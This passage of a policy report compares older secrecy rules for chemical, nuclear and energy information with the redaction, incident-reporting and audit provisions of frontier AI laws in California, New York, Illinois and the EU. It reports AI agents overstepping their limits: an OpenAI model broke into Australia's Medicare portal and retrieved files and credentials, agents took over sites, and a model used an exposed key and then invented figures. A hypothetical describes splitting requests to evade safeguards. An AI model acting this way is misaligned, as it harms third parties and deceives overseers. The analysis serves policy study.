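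Chernila and Pacenza respond with figures from the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, an advocacy group whose tracker recorded 213 incidents in 2025 and 105 in the first months of 2026.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Mid-1994 to mid-1999 | Serious accidents at facilities with risk management plans | About 380 a year |
| EPA | 2014 | Reportable accidents in the programme | 147, or 11.9 per 1,000 facilities |
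| EPA | 2023 | Reportable accidents in the programme | 81, or 7.0 per 1,000 facilities |
| Advocates' tracker | 2025 | Dangerous chemical incidents at any facility | 213 |
| Advocates' tracker | 2025 | Incidents at facilities in the programme | 66 |

The two counts mostly measure different things. EPA counts accidents that involve a listed chemical in a covered process and cause specified harm, such as an injury, an evacuation or significant property damage. The tracker relies largely on news reports and includes facilities and chemicals outside the programme. It lists 66 incidents at facilities in the programme, fewer than the 81 that EPA counted two years earlier, which is consistent with the decline.

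Each count also misses accidents. EPA relies on companies to report their own, and its 2026 proposal mentions facilities that failed to do so as a group that might need stricter rules. News reports can miss a small release in a rural area. EPA's total would not include the explosion at West, because ammonium nitrate is not on the programme's list, and it would not include the peroxide fires at Crosby either. People who live near a plant have good reason to care about these accidents, whichever programme covers them.

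Accidents fell while the worst-case scenarios were in reading rooms and the rest of the plans were off EPA's website, but this does not prove that secrecy was harmless. Other safety rules, better equipment and plant closures could all have reduced accidents, and greater openness might have reduced them further.

### What it costs companies to inform people

EPA estimates that the 2024 rule's requirement to inform neighbours would cost the industry $127 million over ten years. Chernila and Pacenza calculate that this comes to $1,112 a year for each of the 11,510 registered facilities, which they call negligible compared with the revenues of the large companies that own some of the plants.

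In the comment the Heritage Foundation posted, Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny point out that some facilities have five or fewer employees. A small plant would have to work out which languages its neighbours speak and translate documents into them on request. They also note that only the safer technology duties in the 2024 rule cost more than the information duties. They are right that an average can hide a heavy burden on a small business. But the information duties do not begin until 10 May 2027, so the $127 million cost is a forecast, though Bean and Kolodny treat it as money companies have already paid.

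EPA's figures suggest that the cost varies widely. It expects the entire 2026 proposal to save small government bodies in the programme an average of $2,150 over ten years, or $215 a year. If every facility spent about $1,100 a year on information, these bodies would save much more than $215 a year by stopping. Past demand suggests that many small plants would rarely have to translate anything, since local committees covered an average of about 175 facilities and each committee received only one request a year.

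EPA assessed the safer-technology rules by calculating how much accident damage they would have to prevent to cover their cost, and the same test can be applied to the information duties. Accidents at the 662 refineries and chemical plants with the strictest duties under the 2024 rule cost an average of about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The information duties would cover their annual cost if they reduced that damage by about 5%, even without counting accidents at other plants. Nobody has tested whether they would reduce it that much, and EPA now proposes to repeal the duties before they take effect.

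## What AI transparency laws already allow companies to withhold

For chemical plants, reactors and most energy documents, Congress or a federal agency decided what the public could not see. State laws on frontier AI leave most of that decision to the companies that write the documents. California passed the first of these laws in 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In the European Union, by contrast, companies give a regulator their full safety reports and publish much less.

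### What companies must publish

The three state laws cover frontier developers, which they define as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They impose the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what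 it does when it finds them, and how it protects its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The word "summaries" may give companies more room to withhold information than the power to redact does. Suppose a company writes 40 pages on whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It could publish one paragraph reporting that the model stayed below the danger threshold. Because the law requires only a summary, leaving out the rest would probably not count as a redaction, and the company would not have to explain it.

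The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk somewhat limits what companies can withhold. But it excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and without the full assessment, outsiders would find it hard to show that a summary was misleading.

New York requires slightly more, since companies' frameworks must describe their methods "in detail". Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that outsiders can check and compare them more easily.

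California lawmakers' final amendments also removed a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office must keep them confidential. The public might not learn that an assessment exists, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

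### The power to redact

California lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both copy this provision almost word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

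A company must describe what it redacted and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, it might write that it cut two paragraphs about tests of its safeguards because they would help people get around the safeguards. If it thought even that description would help an attacker, it could say less.

The laws let companies redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. A company might have a commercial reason to hide how much computing power it spent on safety testing, while disclosing a method for bypassing its safeguards could be dangerous. Both redactions look the same, so readers have to rely on the company's explanation to tell which reason applies.

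The word "necessary" in the redaction clause should rule out some redactions, because a company would struggle to argue that it was necessary to hide a fact anyone could look up. The clause has no explicit test for whether information is available elsewhere, but the definition of catastrophic risk does. It excludes information that a model provides if people can find something substantially similar elsewhere, which resembles the question RAND asked about maps after 2001.

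No one in either state's government has to check a company's redactions. Neither California nor New York requires companies to file the unredacted text, whereas FERC holds the flood maps that dam owners want to keep secret. A resident who suspects that an AI company has redacted too much can't get the missing passage from the state, because the state usually doesn't have it. The attorney general would have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

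Companies must keep the unredacted text for at least five years, but this requirement sets no date for publishing it. In 2032, a company could make a redaction in its 2027 report permanent by deleting the original passage, unless another law or a lawsuit required it to keep the text. FERC, by contrast, keeps its documents after their five-year designations lapse.

California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract required a company to keep a model's capabilities secret, the company could argue that it did not have to publish them or note the omission. New York's law has no equivalent clause.

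### Incident reports

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

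These laws would therefore not require a company to report the theft of its model weights if nobody had been hurt. A publicly traded company might still have to tell investors under Item 1.05, though the Attorney General could delay the announcement.

California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

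The start of the deadline may matter as much as its length. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's 72 hours can begin when the company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test. A company in New York would therefore have less room than F5 had under the SEC's rule to delay its deadline by putting off a decision about the incident.

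In California, the public cannot get incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments or reports from employees, because the state exempts them from its public records law. The exemption covers every report of these kinds, whether or not its release would do harm. The legislature's stated reason was that the reports "may contain" information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption has no end date, even though the second concern fades once the response is over.

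These exemptions also go further than the federal protection for critical infrastructure information, which covers only what companies volunteer. The AI laws require the reports and keep them confidential.

California's exemption from disclosure may not protect an incident report sent to the federal government. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send such reports after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A federal agency that received one would have to answer FOIA requests for it, and could not rely on California's law to withhold it under Exemption 3, which requires an Act of Congress. The agency could probably use another exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, but it would have to justify the refusal.

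Small drafting errors have left gaps in the other two states' exemptions. New York protects internal-use assessments "pursuant to" its section on publication, but the duty to submit them is in the next section. Illinois protects employee reports made under Section 30 of its Act, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A requester could argue that the exemptions therefore don't cover the intended records. A court might well treat the references as obvious slips, though, and other exemptions might cover the same records.

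### What the annual summaries can show

The public will learn about incidents mainly from yearly state reports that combine them and omit the companies' names. California must produce these reports from 1 January 2027 and New York from 2028, while Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. The reports go to legislators and governors, and the states must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

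So few companies train models of this size that detailed reports are hard to keep anonymous. If one company reported a loss of control in a year when the press had covered a similar event, readers could guess which company it was. To prevent this, an agency might write only that it had reviewed one incident. That would still tell the public more than the Justice Department does about cyber delays.

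New York and Illinois also require their agencies to include other relevant information about the safety of frontier models and to recommend changes to the law. Unlike California's agency, New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including the release of information after an incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. The office could use this power to ask for details of an incident once the danger had passed, or for unredacted frameworks. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final Act is closer to California's law than earlier versions were, so companies may resist rules that would make the two laws diverge again.

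All three states also let a company follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the state approves the federal one. California can approve a federal standard that doesn't require reports to the state, so the state could stop learning of incidents altogether. New York requires companies to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

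### The Illinois auditor

Of the three states, only Illinois guarantees an outsider access to the text that companies redact. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result.

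The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. In return, the company can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises, promise confidentiality and take no copies. It can also restrict note-taking, which even the federal reading rooms for chemical plants allow.

Because the Act's rules on redaction are in the same section as the other duties the auditor checks, the auditor could report that a company had removed passages without good reason or had described the removed passages misleadingly. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to an independent review of redactions.

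But the company also controls how much of that review the public sees. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a short summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the Act still allows the company's redactions, so a private auditor can read passages that the officials who enforce the law can't.

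The Act is not entirely consistent on this point, because it also exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. Lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain an unredacted report sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The company must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, which gives investigators more time than they have under the rule for other documents.

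According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, later amendments added the provisions on auditors' qualifications and on protecting companies' information. The amendments responded to concerns from the AI company Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The agency's involvement suggests that some of the pressure for secrecy came from outside industry, although the report does not say which party asked for which change.

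The arrangement depends on the auditor's independence. A company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has some reason not to dispute the company's redactions. The ban on tying payment to the audit's result does not remove that incentive.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give the government more information than any of the state laws do. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

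A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model, normally by the time they put it on the market. They publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

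The code's incident rules are also broader than the state laws'. A signatory that loses control of its model weights should report within five days, even if nobody has been injured. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Staff at the EU's AI Office must keep business secrets and security information confidential, but the EU has not exempted whole classes of AI reports from public requests the way some US states have. Under a 2001 regulation, anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document. The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests, but it must consider whether there is an overriding public interest in release. If release would harm public security, the Commission can refuse without weighing the public interest. Anyone who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then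 complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

This might not produce many documents, because the AI Act's confidentiality rule gives the Commission another reason to refuse, and it is unclear how courts would reconcile the two laws. A European requester could at least argue that disclosure serves the public interest, an argument that California's exemption does not allow.

| | Who decides what the public sees | Who sees the full safety documents | How long the secrecy lasts | Who can challenge it |
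|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | Nobody outside the company, unless the attorney general investigates or sues | No end date; the company must keep the text for five years | The attorney general |
| New York | The company | As in California | As in California | The attorney general |
| Illinois | The company | An auditor whom the company hires | No end date; the company must keep audit reports for longer | The attorney general, possibly prompted by the auditor |
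| European Union | The company, for published summaries; the Commission, for documents it holds | The AI Office | Generally up to 30 years for documents the Commission holds, or longer for commercial secrets | The Commission; members of the public may request documents and appeal a refusal |

### Who can enforce the limits

In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the disclosure rules. New York also gives enforcement to its attorney general, and New York and Illinois expressly bar private citizens from suing. The 1986 right-to-know law, by contrast, let citizens sue to enforce companies' reporting duties.

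California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The California bill originally allowed $10 million, but lawmakers lowered the limit in the same late amendments that made internal-use assessments confidential. Large developers have annual revenues of at least $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

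An attorney general also needs some reason to suspect that a redaction is improper, and the most likely source is an employee. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Late amendments to California's law excluded contractors. These protections do not cover employees who give the redacted passage to a reporter. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

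### How companies have used this room

AI companies were withholding details before these laws existed. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, did not disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how OpenAI assembled the training data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, so readers could not tell which reason applied to which detail. California's law would not require a company to disclose any of these details today, or to mark their omission as a redaction.

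In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report, with some passages blacked out, on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Alongside it Anthropic published a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic promised that outside reviewers of certain risk reports would see all or nearly all of the text and assess the reasoning publicly.

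A reader of such a report can see where something is missing and get an outside reviewer's opinion of the full report. This is better than an unmarked omission, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers and could change the policy. California's law would not prevent this, because it requires a company only to describe how it uses third parties.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group compared OpenAI's published framework with the company's report on the model and argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not required for this model. The group could not take the question to court itself. If OpenAI had redacted the sentence about when the safeguards applied, the group might not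 have noticed the discrepancy.

### Washington in 2026

No federal law overrode the state rules in 2026, although the Trump administration tried to discourage them. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that only Congress can override state law in this way.

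The administration can still affect what states pass. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

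On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Because the accord is voluntary and unenforceable, it does not displace any state's disclosure rules or give the public a legal right to read the auditors' findings.

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban in a House draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opponents included 203 state legislators from 42 states, who warned that technology companies would use such a provision to get state laws struck down in court.

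In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover these subjects, so the bill could affect both what companies must disclose and what they may withhold.

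Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan proposed a major change on 19 November, which would make the bill a federal minimum and let stronger state protections survive. She has published an outline but not the full text. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

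At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said companies needed consistent rules across all 50 states. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would leave room for stronger state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. If a federal law gave a regulator every unredacted report and a state law required companies to publish more, a court might have to decide whether informing the government matters more than informing the public.

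## How each restriction would work on AI safety information

Lawmakers could apply any of the four older restrictions to a report on what an AI model can do, instead of leaving redaction to the developer.

| | Chemical reading rooms | Nuclear safeguards information | Energy documents (CEII) | Cyber incident delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress chose the documents; EPA and the Justice Department set the terms | The company or NRC staff, applying a statute | The owner when it files; FERC when somebody asks | The Attorney General |
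| By what test | None for individual documents; the rule covers every offsite consequence analysis | Release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage | The document could help someone plan an attack, gives more than a location and is exempt from FOIA | The announcement itself would endanger national security or public safety |
| Who still gets access | Anyone with identification, on paper; officials, electronically | People with a need to know who pass background checks | People who show a need and sign a non-disclosure agreement | The government during the delay, and everyone afterwards |
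| When it ends | No end date | When the information no longer meets the test | The designation lapses after five years unless FERC renews it, but the document stays non-public until FERC releases it | After 120 days at most, unless the SEC allows longer |
| Who reviews it | Nobody, document by document | The presiding officer in a licensing hearing, or a court | FERC's General Counsel, then a court | Nobody outside the government |

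### One report under each restriction

Suppose a developer tests a model before release and concludes that it gives real help with cyberattacks. Its report has four parts:

- The finding. Forty volunteers with basic computer training tried to break into a copy of a hospital's network. Twelve of the 20 who used the model succeeded, against three of the 20 who worked without it.
- The test method. This part explains how the developer chose the volunteers, how long they had, what tools they could use and what counted as success.
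- The safeguards and their gaps. The model refuses most requests for attack code, and a second program screens conversations. An attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces gets past both in three attempts out of ten.
- The working detail. The developer reproduces the prompts that got past the safeguards, transcripts of the break-ins, and a flaw in the hospital's software that its maker has not fixed.

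If the government put the whole report in a reading room, anyone with identification could read it and take notes by hand. Copying by hand slows down someone who wants to compare thousands of chemical plants. It would do little to stop an attacker from using an AI safety report, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards may be a paragraph long and take only a few minutes to copy. It would hinder an honest researcher more, because re-scoring 40 sets of transcripts would require copying out hundreds of pages.

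Under the nuclear approach, the developer would mark the report, and only screened people with a recognised task could read it. The 1980 statute would probably cover the report's working detail but not its finding that the model helps attackers. The looser test that the NRC announced in 2004, whether information could be useful to a terrorist, would cover almost every page, so the public would not learn of that finding.

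FERC's approach would suit readers with a practical reason to see the full report. The developer would file the report with an agency, and a hospital's security manager could request it, explain why and sign an agreement. But the manager could not warn a hospital that had not signed, and a university researcher who found a mistake in the test could not publish it.

A delay would keep the whole report secret for 30 days or more and then release all of it. This would work for the software flaw if the software's maker fixed it in time, but it would be dangerous for prompts that still worked when the delay ended. The Justice Department's test would also be hard to meet for the finding alone, since an attacker cannot use a model that the developer has not released.

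### Which restriction fits which part

The developer should usually publish the finding immediately, including the number of people in each group. An outside researcher can then calculate that the model raised the success rate by 45 percentage points, and that with such small groups the real effect could plausibly be from about 18 to 72 points. If the developer wrote only that the model "provides meaningful help", nobody could check whether the evidence supported this or compare the model with a rival's. A short delay might be justified if the model were already public and its safeguards were failing, because attackers would learn from the announcement which model to try before the developer could respond.

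Most of the test method can be public too. Researchers need to know, for example, whether the volunteers without the model could use a search engine, because a weak comparison group makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The test tasks should not be public, because developers might train later models on them, deliberately or not, and those models would then score well without being more capable. The tasks and transcripts therefore suit release on request under an agreement like FERC's, except that researchers should be free to publish their conclusions once an agency, not the developer, has checked that they reveal no working detail. Researchers could then re-score the attempts and report any partial break-in that the developer had counted as a success.

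Information about safeguards needs to be divided into what is published and what is withheld. The developer can say that it screens conversations and that a certain kind of attack gets through three times in ten. That rate matters to readers because, if attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). The attack method should stay secret until the developer has fixed the weakness, much as the NRC withholds a plant's security weakness until the company corrects it. There should also be a deadline for publishing the method, so that a developer cannot keep it secret by leaving the weakness unfixed. Once the method is published, researchers could use it to test whether the fix works.

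Need-to-know access fits the working detail. The maker of the hospital software needs to know the flaw, government defenders may need the transcripts, and a screened evaluator needs both to confirm that the break-ins happened. Other researchers would have to rely on the evaluator for this part, but they could see a list of the withheld passages, with the length of each, the reason for withholding it and the date of its next review. The list would make it harder for a developer to hide unrelated safety records, as the NRC did at Erwin.

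All of these arrangements except the delay require someone outside the company to hold the full text, and none of the state AI laws guarantees this.

### The Medicare files: 83 days

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model was looking up how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model could not easily find the figure and got into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's national health insurance programme. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of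 an AI agent hacking a government website.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the usual dates for the incident, with the breach on 18 June, its discovery in August and the notice to the government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. These documents support the usual dates, although 18 June is the American date and 10 September is the Australian one. The model entered the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still the morning of 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

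Item 1.05, the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, would not have applied, because it covers harm to a listed company's own systems and data. California's and New York's AI laws would probably not have required a report either, since nobody was hurt. The SEC's timetable is still useful for comparison. The table assumes that OpenAI judged the incident serious on 12 August, and uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the SEC's timetable would have required | Days since the breach |
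|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model entered the portal | | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the incident | The four business days begin | 54 |
| 18 August | | Public report due, unless the Attorney General delays it | 60 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency took the portal offline | | 88 |
| 17 September | | A first 30-day delay ends | 90 |
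| 24 September | The Prime Minister's announcement reached Australia | Report due by 23 September after one delay | 97 |
| 17 October | | A second 30-day delay would end | 120 |

OpenAI's email came 23 days after a four-day deadline would have expired. But the public waited about as long as one approved delay would have allowed. A 30-day delay would have ended on 17 September, and the four business days then allowed for publication would have ended on 23 September, the day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York.

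When the Attorney General delays a company's public report of an attack, the FBI and the Justice Department already know about it, and only the public has to wait. In the OpenAI case, the officials who could have closed the security hole waited too long. OpenAI told nobody at Services Australia for at least 29 days after recording the breach. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

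There was a reasonable case for keeping the breach from the public during those weeks, because the portal was still online with its flaw unrepaired and an announcement could have led other hackers to it. That reason would have disappeared if OpenAI had told the agency promptly. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after the email arrived, despite a weekend in between. At the same pace, an email on 12 August would have led the agency to take the portal offline by 17 August, a day before a four-day deadline for telling the public.

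OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", but its notice was still inaccurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the account it gave that day, as IT-Online quotes it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The SEC's rule instead has a company file what it knows, say what it has not yet determined and amend the report within four business days of finding out. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, came to a similar view, telling a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

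Kwon also promised immediate notice to affected parties in future. By then OpenAI had adopted a timetable for publishing incidents. A member of the minister's staff, citing news reports, noted that it allowed six business days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, those periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August, but the timetable did not apply because it is voluntary and OpenAI announced it on 16 September.

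A deadline that starts with discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. The company found it only because it was reviewing old training and testing runs after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff. An outside evaluator could test that claim by staging a similar breach, but readers of the company's statement cannot check it.

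The government also contributed to the delay in telling the public. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until 19 September. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed. The announcement came nine days after the portal closed. Officials may have needed that time to look for further damage, but under the Justice Department's test, someone would have had to explain what danger an earlier announcement posed.

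On 10 November the Australian government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but not the review itself. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has announced no date for releasing the rest.

### How far a model resembles a chemical plant

Several chemical disclosure rules give extra access to people who live near the plant. This has no AI equivalent, because someone in one country may use a model to attack a hospital in another, and neither the developer nor the hospital knows in advance. The closest substitute would be extra access for people who run exposed systems, such as the security staff of hospitals and utilities. After an incident, the affected organisations can be identified. OpenAI's review named four Australian bodies whose sites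 its models had used, including the Medicare service, which a model broke into, and a health institute, where the models tried and failed to get past access controls.

Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. A tank may stand for decades, but if a developer replaces its leading model after six months, a 120-day delay covers two-thirds of that period, and a five-year designation would last years beyond it. People who want to avoid the model need the warning while it is in use. Long secrecy is also harder to justify, because an attacker gains little from knowing about a gap in a retired model's safeguards.

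Models that people have copied are the exception. The danger in the Blue Plains sewage works' published scenarios went away when the plant replaced its chlorine. A developer can likewise repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that a thief has taken. For those copies, a rule that withheld a gap in the safeguards until the developer fixed it would keep the gap secret forever, while a fixed end date would release a method that still worked. Withholding the method would also achieve less than it seems, since anyone who holds the weights can look for gaps privately or train the safeguards away. An early, plain statement of what the copied model can do would help hospitals and other defenders more.

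Attackers can also test a public model themselves. Anyone with an account can ask it for attack code and see how well the code works, but they can't run a similar test to learn how far a chlorine cloud would travel from a tank. Hiding a capability therefore protects people mostly before the model's release. Afterwards, it mainly forces attackers to do their own careful testing, although that may matter if the model's strongest skills are hard to find.

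Developers object that rivals also read public disclosures. A description of how a model learned to find software flaws, for example, could help a competitor train a similar model. Chemical companies had the same worry, and the 1986 right-to-know law addresses it by letting a company withhold a chemical's specific name as a trade secret. The company must justify the claim to EPA, report the general class of chemical instead, and give the name to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient. An AI law could similarly let a developer withhold a training technique if it justified the secrecy to a regulator and still published the resulting danger.

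AI developers benefit from secrecy, which gives them a reason to overstate its safety value. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after third parties had made them public. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

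Bayer's use of a port security label showed that none of this is unique to AI. If chemical firms' interest in secrecy was not a reason to give up on disclosure, neither is AI developers' interest in secrecy. But that interest is a good reason not to let developers make the final decisions about redactions.

The strongest similarity is that a developer, like a chemical company, can often describe a hazard without giving instructions for causing harm. A worst-case analysis shows neighbours how far a chemical cloud could travel but not how to breach the tank. In one incident that OpenAI published in September, a model found and used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes the incident in two sentences, which show other developers what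 to look for without revealing where to find a key. Gaps in safeguards are harder to describe safely, because naming the trick may be enough to let someone use it. For example, "split the request into pieces" summarises a weakness and also gives most of the method for exploiting it.

### Arguments for confidential reporting

Several proposals for AI borrow from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes later. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a central coordinator that would collect evidence of dangerous AI capabilities from developers and others, then pass important reports to the people best placed to defend against them. The goal is to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability spreads.

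The Medicare incident supports part of their case. A coordinator would have known whom to call at Services Australia, and the message would not have sat in a public inbox. But the plan depends on the coordinator's choice of defenders. A small hospital that the coordinator overlooked would know no more than the public, and researchers could not check whether the right reports were being passed on. The coordinator could address much of this objection, without exposing details early, by publishing an annual count of reports received and forwarded and setting a date after which each finding became public.

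Companies may also stay silent because a report can be used against them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Australian review recommended that the government explore protections for AI developers and others who report incidents and near misses, similar to its existing "Limited Use" protections. The existing protections restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack, so that asking for help does not give regulators evidence against the company. The American protection for volunteered infrastructure reports has the same purpose.

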